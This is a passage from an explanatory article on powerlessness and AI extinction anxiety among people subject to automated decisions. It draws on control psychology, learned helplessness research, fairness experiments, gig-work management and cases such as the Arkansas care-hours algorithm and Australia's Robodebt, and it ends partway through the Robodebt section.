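# Powerlessness and Fear of Extinction under More Capable Machine Decision-Makers

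## What powerlessness and extinction fear mean

Powerlessness is a person's sense that neither they nor their group can affect a decision or outcome. Extinction fear, in debates about artificial intelligence, is the worry that AI will kill all or nearly all humans. Psychologists and sociologists have studied powerlessness since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly as a question of control. Research on extinction fear is much newer. The two subjects now overlap because governments and firms are handing more decisions about people to software, and because many people expect later software to become more capable than humans.

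Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, depended on a state programme that paid an aide to help her get out of bed, get to the bathroom and eat. She had 56 hours of help a week, the maximum. In 2016 an assessor asked the usual questions, typed the answers into a computer and told Dobbs that she would now get 32 hours, though her condition had not improved. The state had begun to set hours with an algorithm, and neither Dobbs nor the assessor seemed to understand what had happened. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) quotes Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued Arkansas over the system, as saying that for more than a year and a half the state had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically".

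An office worker with no connection to the technology industry might read that some of the researchers building AI think their work may kill everyone, and take that worry to a therapist. Therapists do hear a good deal about AI. In The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, the Silicon Valley therapist Candice Thompson says clients regularly bring up such fears, including clients outside the industry.

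Dobbs and the office worker both worry about a system that they do not understand and that is more powerful than they are, and they have no say in what its operators do with it. But the two systems are powerful in different ways. The Arkansas algorithm had power over Dobbs because the state treated its output as a decision. It was no cleverer than the assessor. It used about 60 items from the assessment to sort people into categories by something like a flowchart, and it fitted on some 20 printed pages. The office worker worries about ability, and in particular about superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work.

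Current systems provide some basis for that worry. In late 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still have trouble with open-ended research. In October, the research group Epoch AI reported that two leading models, when asked to invent a training method, achieved 15% and 2% of the gain from a recent one devised by humans.

The two people also have different kinds of evidence. Dobbs personally lost 24 hours of help a week and could count them. Extinction, if it happens at all, would be a future loss shared by everyone, so the office worker can judge the risk only by other people's arguments.

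### Control, and the belief that one has it

In *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, Skinner (1996) analysed more than 100 terms related to control and organised them partly by separating objective control, what a person can in fact bring about, from subjective control, what the person believes they can bring about. Perceived control is a form of subjective control. It is a person's belief that their own actions can change what happens to them. The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* divides it into contingency (whether the outcome can be controlled) and competence (whether the person is capable of controlling it). For example, Dobbs could have been certain that some official had the authority to restore her hours and still not have known how to get that official to do it.

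*Self-efficacy* (Bandura, 1977) similarly distinguishes outcome expectancy from self-efficacy. An outcome expectancy is a person's estimate that a given behaviour will lead to certain outcomes. Self-efficacy is the conviction that one can carry out the behaviour. Research on warnings uses the term response efficacy for the belief that a remedy would work, which is close to Bandura's outcome expectancy. The office worker has the self-efficacy to write to a legislator but doubts that the letter would do anything.

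In Bandura's theory, self-efficacy affects whether people try to cope, how hard they try and how long they keep going. It comes mainly from their own successes, and less from watching others, hearing encouragement or reading their own bodily state. People who stop early keep their fears because they miss the experience that might have corrected them. Bandura added that people also need the skill and a reason to act. Much of the evidence came from treating phobias, where the feared activity is fairly safe and persistence therefore helps, whereas a benefits appeal may fail however confident the claimant is.

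Locus of control is a broader idea. The psychologist Julian Rotter introduced it in 1966, and LearnLab's *Locus of Control*, a reference page on education research, reproduces the definition. People with an internal locus of control expect outcomes to follow from their own behaviour or lasting characteristics. People with an external locus attribute outcomes to luck, fate or powerful others, or see outcomes as "unpredictable because of the great complexity of the forces surrounding" them. A state agency running software that its own staff cannot explain seems to be both powerful and too complex to predict, so a claimant who says so is not necessarily displaying a personality trait.

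Rotter meant a general outlook that people carry from one situation to the next. According to the psychology paper *Stability of, and Associations Between, Parent and Child Locus of Control Expectancies*, this outlook has the most influence in new or ambiguous situations, and less as people gain experience. If so, it should affect how a person thinks about extinction, which nobody has lived through, more than how they think about their fifth encounter with a benefits office. This is an extrapolation, since Rotter's theory was not about machines.

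The sociologist Melvin Seeman's *On The Meaning of Alienation* (1959) treats powerlessness as one of five meanings of alienation, alongside meaninglessness, normlessness, isolation and self-estrangement. Seeman defines it as an individual's expectation that their own behaviour cannot bring about the outcomes they seek. This definition leaves out groups, which can sometimes achieve what an individual cannot. In South Africa, a think tank, the Institute for Economic Justice, and a civil society movement, #PayTheGrants, went to court over the automated vetting of applicants for a relief grant. Few of the applicants could have brought such a case alone. The High Court found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley recounts in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government has appealed.

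### Learned helplessness and its revision

Learned helplessness means giving up trying to control outcomes after one's actions have repeatedly failed to affect them. The idea came from a University of Pennsylvania laboratory, where researchers noticed that dogs exposed to inescapable shocks later failed to escape shocks they could easily have avoided. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) investigated whether this failure was caused by the shocks themselves or by the dogs' lack of control over them.

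The experiment compared three groups of eight dogs. The escape group hung in a cloth harness and received 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. A dog could end each shock by pressing a panel beside its head. The "yoked" group hung in the same harness and received 64 shocks, each as long as the escape group's average on that trial, but pressing the panel had no effect. The third group received no shocks in the harness. The escape and yoked dogs therefore received about the same amount of shock, but only the escape dogs could stop it.

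All the dogs then had ten trials in a shuttle box, which had two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. The harnessed dogs had their trials a day after the shocks. In each trial, the lights went off, and ten seconds later a current ran through the floor until the dog jumped the barrier or the trial timed out. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on nine or more of the ten trials. One untreated dog did as badly, but no dog in the escape group did. A week later Seligman and Maier put the six yoked dogs back in the box, and five failed every trial.

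The groups were small, and Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs from the escape group because the dogs never learned to use the panel. Excluding them could have exaggerated the result. They tested one of the two in the shuttle box anyway, and it escaped normally. The other was too ill to test.

In their second experiment, nine dogs first learned to escape shocks in the shuttle box, then had the inescapable shocks in the harness, then went back to the box. They escaped about as well as dogs that had never had the inescapable shocks. In the harness, they had also pressed the useless panels more often than dogs without that earlier success. Another nine dogs began with shuttle-box shocks that they could not end, and these dogs gained no protection. So the dogs needed earlier experience of controlling the shocks, and familiarity with the box and with shock was not enough.

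*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) defines control by comparing two probabilities. Let P(O | A) be the probability of an outcome O, such as the end of a shock, when the animal performs act A, and P(O | not A) the probability when it does not. The animal has control over the outcome if the two differ for some act, and no control if they are equal for every act. The original theory held that the yoked dogs learned that their acts made no difference to the outcome, expected the same in the shuttle box, and so had little reason to try.

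The pattern also appeared in people. Hiroto (1974) used inescapable noise in place of shock and found that people with an external locus of control became more helpless than those with an internal one. People told that the task depended on chance also became more helpless than those told it depended on skill. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) showed that the effect carries over between different kinds of task. Insoluble problems left people worse at escaping noise, and inescapable noise left them worse at solving anagrams. Of the conditions used in this research, the insoluble problems most resemble a form that an office keeps rejecting.

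In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) concluded that their original theory "got it backwards". Passivity is the default response to prolonged aversive events, so animals do not have to learn it. It comes from serotonin-releasing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. Animals do learn control. When an act works, circuits in the medial prefrontal cortex detect this and damp down the brainstem response.

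The evidence comes mostly from rats that either could or could not end a shock to the tail by turning a wheel. Baratta and colleagues report that silencing the serotonin cells abolished the later effects of uncontrollable shock, and that activating the cells with drugs produced the same effects without any shock. The new account also addresses why the helplessness usually wore off in two or three days, sooner than expected if the rats had learned a general lesson about the world. However, most of the rats were male, and control did not prevent some effects of stress. Rats that could stop the shocks and rats that could not both lost interest in sugar water, ran less on their wheels, and had the same surge of stress hormones.

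Seligman and Maier's 1967 observations still stand, and researchers still call the behaviour learned helplessness. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, continue to link a repeated sense of lacking control to helplessness, and helplessness to depression. But the 2016 revision changes what one would ask about Dobbs. Under the 1967 theory, one would ask what taught her that nothing works. In the 2016 theory, passivity does not have to be learned, so one would ask instead whether anything she tried ever succeeded.

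Neither version fits extinction well. The animals and human volunteers had all been through real trials, but the office worker has been through none. Someone who is indifferent to human extinction may look like a yoked dog but have become that way for a different reason, such as accepting an argument or copying friends.

### Fear, anxiety and the word "existential"

Psychologists usually use "fear" for the response to a definite threat close at hand and "anxiety" for apprehension about something vaguer or further off. By those definitions, Dobbs fears her next reassessment, while the office worker is anxious. "Extinction fear" is still the ordinary phrase for the worry that AI will kill all or nearly all humans. "AI anxiety" is a much broader term for unease about AI in general. Questionnaires that measure it include items on learning to use the technology and losing work to it, so a person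 could score high without having thought about extinction.

The word "existential" is more ambiguous. Existential anxiety is distress about death, meaning, emptiness or guilt, an old subject in psychotherapy. In writing about AI, an existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The therapists in The Week's article use both senses. Thompson speaks of an "existential threat". The psychologist Yuxin Sun traces clients' "existential dread" to losing control and any sense of meaning, which is existential anxiety in the clinical sense. None of the clinicians says that clients expect everyone to die, and the worries the article lists are about work, natural resources, privacy and security.

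A therapist being fully booked is weak evidence that clients fear extinction. An illustrator who no longer sees the point of drawing may have severe existential anxiety and still think talk of extinction is nonsense. Conversely, an engineer might believe the chance of extinction is one in ten without fearing it much.

### Felt and actual powerlessness

Skinner's distinction between objective and subjective control is useful here because a person can feel powerless without being so, or be powerless without feeling it. Actual and perceived control can therefore combine in four ways.

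Dobbs after 2016 is a case of both together. She felt that she could do nothing about the cut, and she was largely right. By De Liban's count, 196 people had appealed at one point and nine had won, most of them with legal aid and on procedural grounds. Her loss of power was not total, since a federal judge later ruled against the state and her hours came back for a time. Before 2016 she had neither the feeling nor the loss. Assessors had wide leeway, so what she told them could change the result, and reassessments did not worry her. (Arkansas officials said that this same leeway invited favouritism. A claimant's power to influence a decision does not make the decision fair.)

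People probably often feel powerless when a remedy exists, though this is hard to document. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* describes the case of Randy Leger Diaz, a former US Marine. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused him monthly compensation for most of his conditions. After his attorney asked for a higher-level review, the department admitted errors in gathering medical evidence, and he eventually received compensation for some of the rejected claims. The department denies that its automated tool causes errors. Whatever caused the errors, a veteran who took the same refusal as final would have felt powerless even though a review could have helped.

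The remaining combination is a loss of power that nobody feels. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes software that US disability examiners must use when they first decide a claim. The Social Security Administration once changed the software, without amending the regulation, so that examiners could no longer base a decision on one particular rule. A claimant would see only the finished explanation, which would not show that the software had ruled out this option. Talbert does not show that anyone lost a benefit this way, and the agency meant to stop examiners from using the rule inadvertently, but claimants lost the chance to object. A similar loss is possible in Britain. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps to choose which benefit claims staff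 will review, and that the department keeps some of the criteria confidential. Staff still make the decisions, but claimants cannot dispute criteria they do not know about.

The office worker is harder to classify. One person has almost no influence over whether a company builds superintelligence, so the worker's feeling of powerlessness is accurate for an individual. But the strength of that feeling doesn't help to show whether several million voters, or a government, are also powerless.

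## Why unexplained machine decisions leave people feeling powerless

A loan applicant who gets an automated refusal will probably want to know the reason, and then look for someone to argue with. They may wonder whether anyone considered their circumstances, and they have to decide whether it is worth trying again. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, as distinct from the bank employee who operates the system. Early on, the applicant can face opacity, which means that those affected cannot find out how someone or something reached a decision. The decision can also lack contestability, meaning that the applicant has no practical way to challenge it with someone who can change it.

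Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately and have seldom measured perceived control. More often, they ask volunteers to read about a decision on a stranger's loan or job and rate its fairness. Unfairness and powerlessness often go together, but most people think a lottery is fair even though nobody can influence it. Fairness ratings are therefore only indirect evidence of how powerless people feel.

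### Looking for a reason

The most direct accounts of powerlessness come from workshops that Google researchers held with the market research firm Ipsos in late 2019. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes five three-hour sessions with 12 people each, two in Germany and one each in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. After an hour's introduction to AI, participants discussed imaginary systems for tasks such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and diagnosing strokes. They had to choose between systems that differed in accuracy and in how far people could understand or challenge the results. Typically, the most accurate system was right 95% of the time and gave no reasons.

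Participants kept returning to the other 5%. Some compared the system to poker or dice, since a person could land in the unlucky group by chance and never learn why. A German participant said of an unexplained loan refusal that "you cannot escape from this hamster's wheel". Another pointed out that a job applicant rejected without explanation could not prepare any better for the next application.

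Workshop participants wanted explanations for practical purposes. A reason might reveal an error in the data, give them grounds for an appeal, or show them what to change next time. Some also saw an explanation as a sign of respect. But few needed to hear why a camera had fined them for running a red light, and in the stroke scenario participants often put accuracy first. One Finn said that a good explanation is little comfort to someone already in a casket. The researchers sometimes exaggerated the trade-off between accuracy and explanation to prompt discussion, so the workshops don't show how often these worries would come up unprompted.

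Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, investigated whether the style of an explanation matters. They wrote cases in which a computer turned someone down, for instance for a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, and they attached one of four kinds of explanation:

- *Input influence* lists the factors and how much each counted for or against the person.
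- *Sensitivity* gives the change in each factor that would have altered the result.
- *Case-based* describes a similar person from the past. Sarah, 35, misses the cheapest insurance because Claire, a 38-year-old with much the same driving record, went on to have an accident.
- *Demographic* gives statistics for people of the same sex, age or occupation.

In an online experiment, 325 British adults rated 12 cases each. Four groups each saw one style of explanation throughout, and a fifth group saw no explanations. The style made little difference to how fair or deserved the decisions seemed. It did matter when another 65 people saw the same refusal explained in all four styles. Case-based explanations did worst, most consistently in comparison with sensitivity explanations. Someone who gets one refusal with one explanation has nothing to compare it with, so a bank that only changes its style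 of explanation may achieve little. This does not mean that people are indifferent to getting no explanation.

Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people as they worked through the cases. One approved of a refusal explaining that £2,000 more income would have been enough. Another dismissed the statistic that 1.5% of women had their accounts frozen as "no information you can do anything with". Participants also objected to decisions based on a person's sex or birthplace. These comments suggest that an explanation restores perceived control mainly when it identifies something the person can change. People who learn that a decision rested on something they can't change could be better informed but just as powerless. In the online data, understanding the process also correlated only moderately (0.40) with thinking it fair.

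### Someone to argue with

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an authority makes decisions, whereas distributive justice concerns who gets what. Much research on procedural justice is about voice, the chance to put one's case to the decision-maker.

People value voice, the chance to comment on a decision, partly but not only because it could get them a better outcome. In a 1990 study by the psychologists E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set students a work target. Students who could comment before the experimenter fixed the target judged the procedure fairest. Those who could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still judged it fairer than students who could not comment at all.

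A common explanation is that people learn about their standing in a group from how its authorities treat them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, apply this to computers, which may seem neutral but may also make people feel treated as data points. Fair treatment can also make a bad outcome easier to accept. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, cite research in which employees who thought their employer's procedures were fair stayed committed to the organisation even when unhappy with their outcomes.

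In most automated decisions, no one listens to the person affected. Binns and colleagues considered using a standard question from research on human decisions, which asks people whether they could express their views and feelings. People in early tests found it hard to interpret, partly because the cases were hypothetical and partly because the question made little sense for a computer, so the researchers dropped it. Their study therefore doesn't measure what people lose when they can't express their views.

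The workshop participants wanted to be able to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the rules, which Woodruff and colleagues call "negotiability". Even a good appeals process might not provide this, because an appeal usually argues that the decision-maker got the facts wrong or misapplied the rules. An American participant gave the example of a family left with huge medical bills after a child falls out of a tree. Another had phoned a credit card company twice in one day and got two different answers, and saw this as a point in favour of humans. A British participant who worked in social housing was happy for a chatbot to tell tenants how to pay their rent, but wanted a human to deal with tenants who couldn't pay it. This flexibility also allows favouritism, as Arkansas officials said of Tammy Dobbs's assessors.

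Hermstrüwer and Langenbach measured how much human involvement people want in government decisions. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about decisions on where to send police patrols, which students a school should admit and where to settle refugees. Each participant saw the same level of human involvement in all three. Participants rated the fairness of each procedure from 1 to 7, without knowing how any individual case turned out.

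| Who decides | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| A human, who always analyses the case as well as seeing the computer's analysis | 5.20 |
| A human without a computer | 4.89 |
| A human with the final say, who usually relies on the computer alone | 4.84 |
| A computer that no human can override | 4.64 |

The differences are small, and even the computer acting alone scored above the midpoint. Participants preferred the close combination of human and computer partly because they expected it to be more accurate. Doubts about accuracy did not explain the lower score for the computer alone, so participants seem to have objected to leaving humans out for some other reason.

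The version in which a human only sometimes looked at the case scored 4.84, which is statistically indistinguishable from the score for a purely human decision. This is a little worrying, because a government might be able to reassure people by adding an official who nearly always follows the computer. Citizens would feel that someone was in charge but have hardly any better chance of changing the result.

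Newman and colleagues found people less accepting of decisions in which a human had only a limited role. They asked 189 people about how a company set bonuses. An algorithm whose results the human resources (HR) team could adjust by up to 10% seemed about as unfair as an algorithm alone. An HR team that could consult an algorithm seemed about as fair as an HR team alone. The two experiments may differ because the government official could overrule the computer completely, whereas the HR team could make only small adjustments. But Newman and colleagues had fewer than 50 people per version on average, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit from those adjustments.

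### Being seen as an individual

The phrase in the title of Binns and colleagues' paper comes from an interviewee who objected to judging a man by the success rate of people like him. But another participant thought it reasonable to deny a young man cheap insurance because young men have more accidents.

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, found that people's reactions to an algorithm's decision depend heavily on the task. In a 2016 experiment, 228 Americans each read one of four short stories about work, in which either a manager or an algorithm made the decision. Lee chose two tasks that people associate with mechanical skill and two with human judgement. Participants rated how fair the decision was and guessed how the worker would feel, both on scales from 1 to 7. Higher emotion scores mean more positive feelings.

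| Decision | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Emotion, manager | Emotion, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 | 4.70 | 4.61 |
| Calling a café worker in at short notice | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.07 | 2.86 |
| Choosing applicants for interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 4.55 | 3.75 |
| Evaluating a call-centre worker | 6.11 | 3.39 | 4.39 | 3.23 |

For the factory and the café, the differences between manager and algorithm could easily be due to chance. For hiring and evaluation they are large, and trust in the call-centre evaluation was 5.00 for a manager and 2.48 for an algorithm. Lee had wrongly predicted that people would think algorithms fairer at these two tasks, because algorithms have no favourites, and that they would react less emotionally to something without intentions. One participant said that a job applicant "would feel like a machine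 being chosen by a machine". Many doubted that software could recognise a good personality or allow for a bad day. Some also thought that a worker might take pride in being chosen by a manager but not in being chosen by an algorithm.

The café scores are low for both the human and the machine. Most participants objected to calling someone in with a few hours' notice, whoever did it. A bad decision from a human can easily seem less fair than a routine one from a machine. Lee's participants were also guessing at a fictional worker's feelings, and each version of each story had fewer than 30 participants on average.

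Newman and colleagues studied what people mean when they say a machine reduces them to a number. They divide the complaint into quantification, which turns personal qualities into figures, and decontextualisation, which ignores how those figures fit together and the circumstances behind them. In one experiment, 197 students read about a performance review by either a manager or an algorithm. Both would use the same information, including a video in which employees could put their results in context. The students still expected more quantification from the algorithm (4.80 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale) and thought it less fair (3.87 against 4.35).

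Another experiment suggests that transparency may not solve the problem. Newman and colleagues told 213 students that they were about to record a video interview, and that high scorers would be considered for future jobs. Some of the students also learned what the evaluator would look for. This made evaluation by a human seem fairer but made no difference for evaluation by an algorithm, perhaps because people who doubt that software can judge tone of voice aren't reassured by hearing that it will.

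The effect was much weaker in a real workplace. Newman and colleagues showed 1,654 employees of a private university a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. They rated its fairness 3.52 on average if an HR team would make the decisions and 3.35 if an algorithm would, so they disliked both. What the process emphasised mattered slightly more. The average rating was 3.58 when it emphasised qualities such as leadership and 3.30 when it emphasised figures such as hours worked. Some of the resentment people express towards algorithms may be resentment of scoring, which human managers also do.

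### Deciding whether to try again

People feel less powerless after a refusal if another institution might accept them. German participants in the workshops noticed that automation could remove this possibility. One said that a person can now go to three institutions that may apply different criteria. If all of them used the same AI system, it would make no difference whether someone sent a hundred applications or a thousand. Consistency may be a virtue within one bank, but when a whole industry uses the same system, a single mistake can exclude someone permanently.

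This expectation resembles the one in the original theory of learned helplessness. But the participants were imagining a future system, and nobody tested whether they would stop applying.

There is better evidence that a little control changes behaviour, but it comes from people who use algorithms to make forecasts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that forecasters often preferred a human to a statistical algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better. One cause was that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after both made the same mistake.

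A year later, the same researchers tried to reduce the aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), they gave people forecasting tasks with money at stake and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. The preference held even when their changes were limited to 10%, 5% or 2%. A 2% adjustment cannot fix a bad forecast, so people apparently wanted some say in the result more than the power to correct it.

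The forecasters held this control themselves. In the bonus experiment by Newman and colleagues, only the HR team could make adjustments, not the employees whose bonuses were at stake. This may be why a 10% adjustment did so little for perceived fairness. A closer test would let loan applicants correct an entry in their own file, or choose which evidence the system considers, and then ask how much control they felt they had. It would also check whether their changes ever altered a decision, since the forecasting results suggest that even a nearly useless adjustment can make people content.

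### The objection that humans are opaque too

Judges don't usually explain how they assessed a defendant, and a recruiter may be unable to say why one candidate seemed better. If people accept this from humans, they may be applying a double standard when they object to unexplained machine decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, argue that people only think they understand human decisions better than machine decisions.

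People tend to believe they understand how a thing works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and Bonezzi and colleagues used it in three experiments with about 400 online participants each. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist makes a particular decision, or the way an algorithm makes the same one. Half the participants had to write out an explanation before giving their rating.

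| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Evaluating a video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing a disease from a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People overestimated how well they understood both human and machine decisions, but they overestimated more for humans. After participants tried to explain the decision, most of the gap between their perceived understanding of the human and of the machine disappeared for the judge and the radiologist. For the recruiter, the gap shrank by more than half, to 0.80.

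Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to projection: people imagine how they would decide and assume that another human does much the same. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting who will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are bad at it. After trying to explain the decision process, the first group's sense of understanding fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. In the second group it fell by only 0.48 points for the judge, and the illusion was no longer reliably larger for the judge than for the algorithm. In another experiment, the illusion was also smaller among participants who first described how they differed from a radiologist.

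The experiments are good evidence against one common defence of human decision-makers, that people at least know how they think. They also weaken the case for demanding explanations from software but not from judges. However, they don't make the algorithm any clearer. Participants were right to say they understood it poorly, and if anything they were still too confident. The results might therefore support treating judges and software equally by asking judges to explain more.

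People can have some control over a human decision without understanding it. The American who phoned the card company twice improved the odds of a favourable answer without knowing why the two employees disagreed. A judge may listen to a lawyer who doesn't understand the judge's reasoning, and a higher court may overturn the judgment. Bonezzi and colleagues asked participants how well they understood decisions, not whether they could influence them. Being able to contest a decision matters more than understanding it to someone who wants a different answer.

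But people who are articulate, well connected or of the right background will get more out of a human official's discretion than people the official distrusts. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment on traffic enforcement in which Black participants saw a picture suggesting that few of the local police were Black. They preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer. A person who expects prejudice may find a machine less threatening than an official, even though they can't negotiate with it.

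### When people prefer the algorithm

Algorithm aversion is not universal. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This preference was weaker when participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with professional forecasting experience.

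These results are easier to reconcile with algorithm aversion than they may seem. Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion in people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, which Logg and colleagues' participants had not. Those participants could also ignore a bad estimate of a stranger's weight with little consequence, whereas a job applicant cannot ignore a rejection.

Even so, people do sometimes prefer the machine. In other studies that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review, students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer than admissions by a committee, and public employees preferred algorithms for simple tasks and humans for complex ones. A study of 600 people found no difference in perceived fairness between bail decisions made by a judge with a computer program and those made by a judge without one. Yet people rated a human judge as fairer than an algorithmic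 judge across three kinds of legal decision. Lee's distinction between mechanical and human tasks explains some of these results, but not the one on university admissions.

All of these researchers collected their data before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and most of them described the machine to participants only as an "algorithm" or a "computer". Lee expected attitudes to shift as software took over tasks that people had thought of as human, and Woodruff and colleagues noted that future systems might show more empathy or flexibility. Current systems can converse, ask about someone's circumstances and produce a reason for a refusal on request. This could restore some of the voice that people miss, but it could also strengthen the illusion that Bonezzi and colleagues found, since people project their own thinking more readily onto things that resemble them. An applicant might feel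 understood by a patient, sympathetic chatbot even if nothing they said could have changed the decision.

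## Life under automated decisions in work and welfare

Most volunteers in the fairness experiments judged a decision about a stranger, and their involvement ended there. Couriers, warehouse workers and benefit claimants can live with automated decisions for years, and they lose money when the decisions are wrong. Nobody randomly assigned them to a human or an algorithm, so their experience is harder to interpret than an experiment. But it shows what people do after a refusal, which the experiments mostly didn't.

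### How software manages workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, rate, pay or dismiss workers. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) summarises an analysis by the management researchers Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, who found that employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting their options or recommending one, to evaluate them by recording and rating what they do, and to discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others.

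In a warehouse, a handheld scanner may show a worker which item to fetch next and log the time of every scan. The worker sees the next task and perhaps a target rate, but not how the company set it. In 2019 the technology site The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system.

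Gig workers often have no supervisor. An app offers a driver a trip and a fare, and the driver has a few seconds to accept. The driver can't see who else got the offer or why the fare is lower than yesterday's. Passengers then rate the driver, and the company can close, or "deactivate," a driver's account. *Working for an Algorithm* (2020), by Curchod and colleagues, describes a similar problem for sellers on eBay. Buyers' ratings fed into scores that affected a seller's standing on the site, and sellers had little chance to dispute a rating with either the buyer or the software.

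### When workers cannot plan

Donoghue (2025), in *Freedom under algorithms*, argues that this kind of management takes away part of a person's freedom. Donoghue starts from a feminist account of freedom, in which free people express who they are by making choices that serve their own goals, and adds that they can do so only if they can reasonably foresee the results of those choices. Suppose a diner always orders the healthiest dish but gets a random plate each time. She is still choosing, but her choices do nothing for her health, so she has no control in the sense used in helplessness research.

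Donoghue calls the loss of this ability under algorithmic management the "foresight endangerment problem", and gives it a technical and a social cause. The technical cause is that the software keeps adapting, so the same decision by a driver can lead to different results as demand shifts and the company updates its model. British couriers and union representatives told Donoghue about account deactivations that seemed to have no reason. One driver for Amazon Flex, Amazon's delivery app, thought that people who did the job properly were mostly fine, but that some lost their accounts anyway. Donoghue calls such decisions random only in the sense that they look random to the worker.

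Workers respond by being overcautious. Uber promises not to penalise drivers who cancel a trip because they feel unsafe, but Donoghue cites research that found drivers still accepted passengers who seemed dangerous because they feared deactivation. They couldn't predict whether they would lose their income if they refused. The same uncertainty affects decisions outside work, such as whether someone can afford a child.

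Losing an account can cause serious hardship. In a 2023 survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States, two in three had experienced a temporary or permanent deactivation, and 81% said driving was their main source of income. After deactivation, 18% lost their car and 12% lost their home. Two organisations that campaign for drivers, the Asian Law Caucus and Rideshare Drivers United, ran the survey. Drivers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the figures are better evidence of the harm deactivation can cause than of how often it happens.

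A plausible social cause of powerlessness is that workers can't get to know software as they would a boss. They can learn a human manager's habits, ask colleagues what the manager is like, and notice bad moods, all of which help them predict the manager's decisions. But Bonezzi and colleagues found that people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers, so workers may have been less able to predict their managers than they thought.

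A bigger weakness in Donoghue's technical argument is that an algorithm can be inscrutable and still produce predictable results. Donoghue treats unpredictability as an unavoidable result of making algorithms more capable, and gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program whose moves in the board game Go struck commentators as alien. Yet the result of its games was easy to predict, and it beat its predecessor 100–0. A ride-hailing company could likewise use an inscrutable model to match drivers with passengers and still pay by a published formula. The ADCU, a British drivers' union, is campaigning for a formula of £2.50 a mile plus 50p a minute. A driver could then work out beforehand that a six-mile trip lasting 20 minutes would pay £25. Unpredictable pay is therefore largely the company's choice. This fits an argument that Adensamer and colleagues cite from other researchers, that firms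 use such software to pass the cost of their inefficiencies on to workers.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by Reuben Binns and colleagues, measured some of this unpredictability. It compared 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom before and after Uber began to set fares dynamically. After the change, pay was lower, Uber's share was higher, drivers waited longer for jobs, and both jobs and pay were harder to predict. The drivers were volunteers, but the analysis used records of what Uber had paid them and did not depend on their memory or mood.

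The evidence on stress is weaker than the stories suggest. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples with about 23,000 people. Monitored workers were only slightly more stressed on average (a correlation of 0.11), and monitoring had almost no correlation with performance. But the samples include a lot of ordinary monitoring, such as recording calls, where a human still decides what to do with the results. Drivers whose rent depends on an account that could be closed tomorrow may be in a very different position, but the meta-analysis can't settle that.

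### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated debt-collection scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, which claimants have to report. The scheme took a person's total income from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

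Suppose a casual worker is employed by one company all year but gets shifts in only 13 of the 26 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each. The worker claims benefits for the other 13 and truthfully reports no income. The system averages the A$26,000 total to A$1,000 for every fortnight. The worker then appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, and the system calculates a debt.

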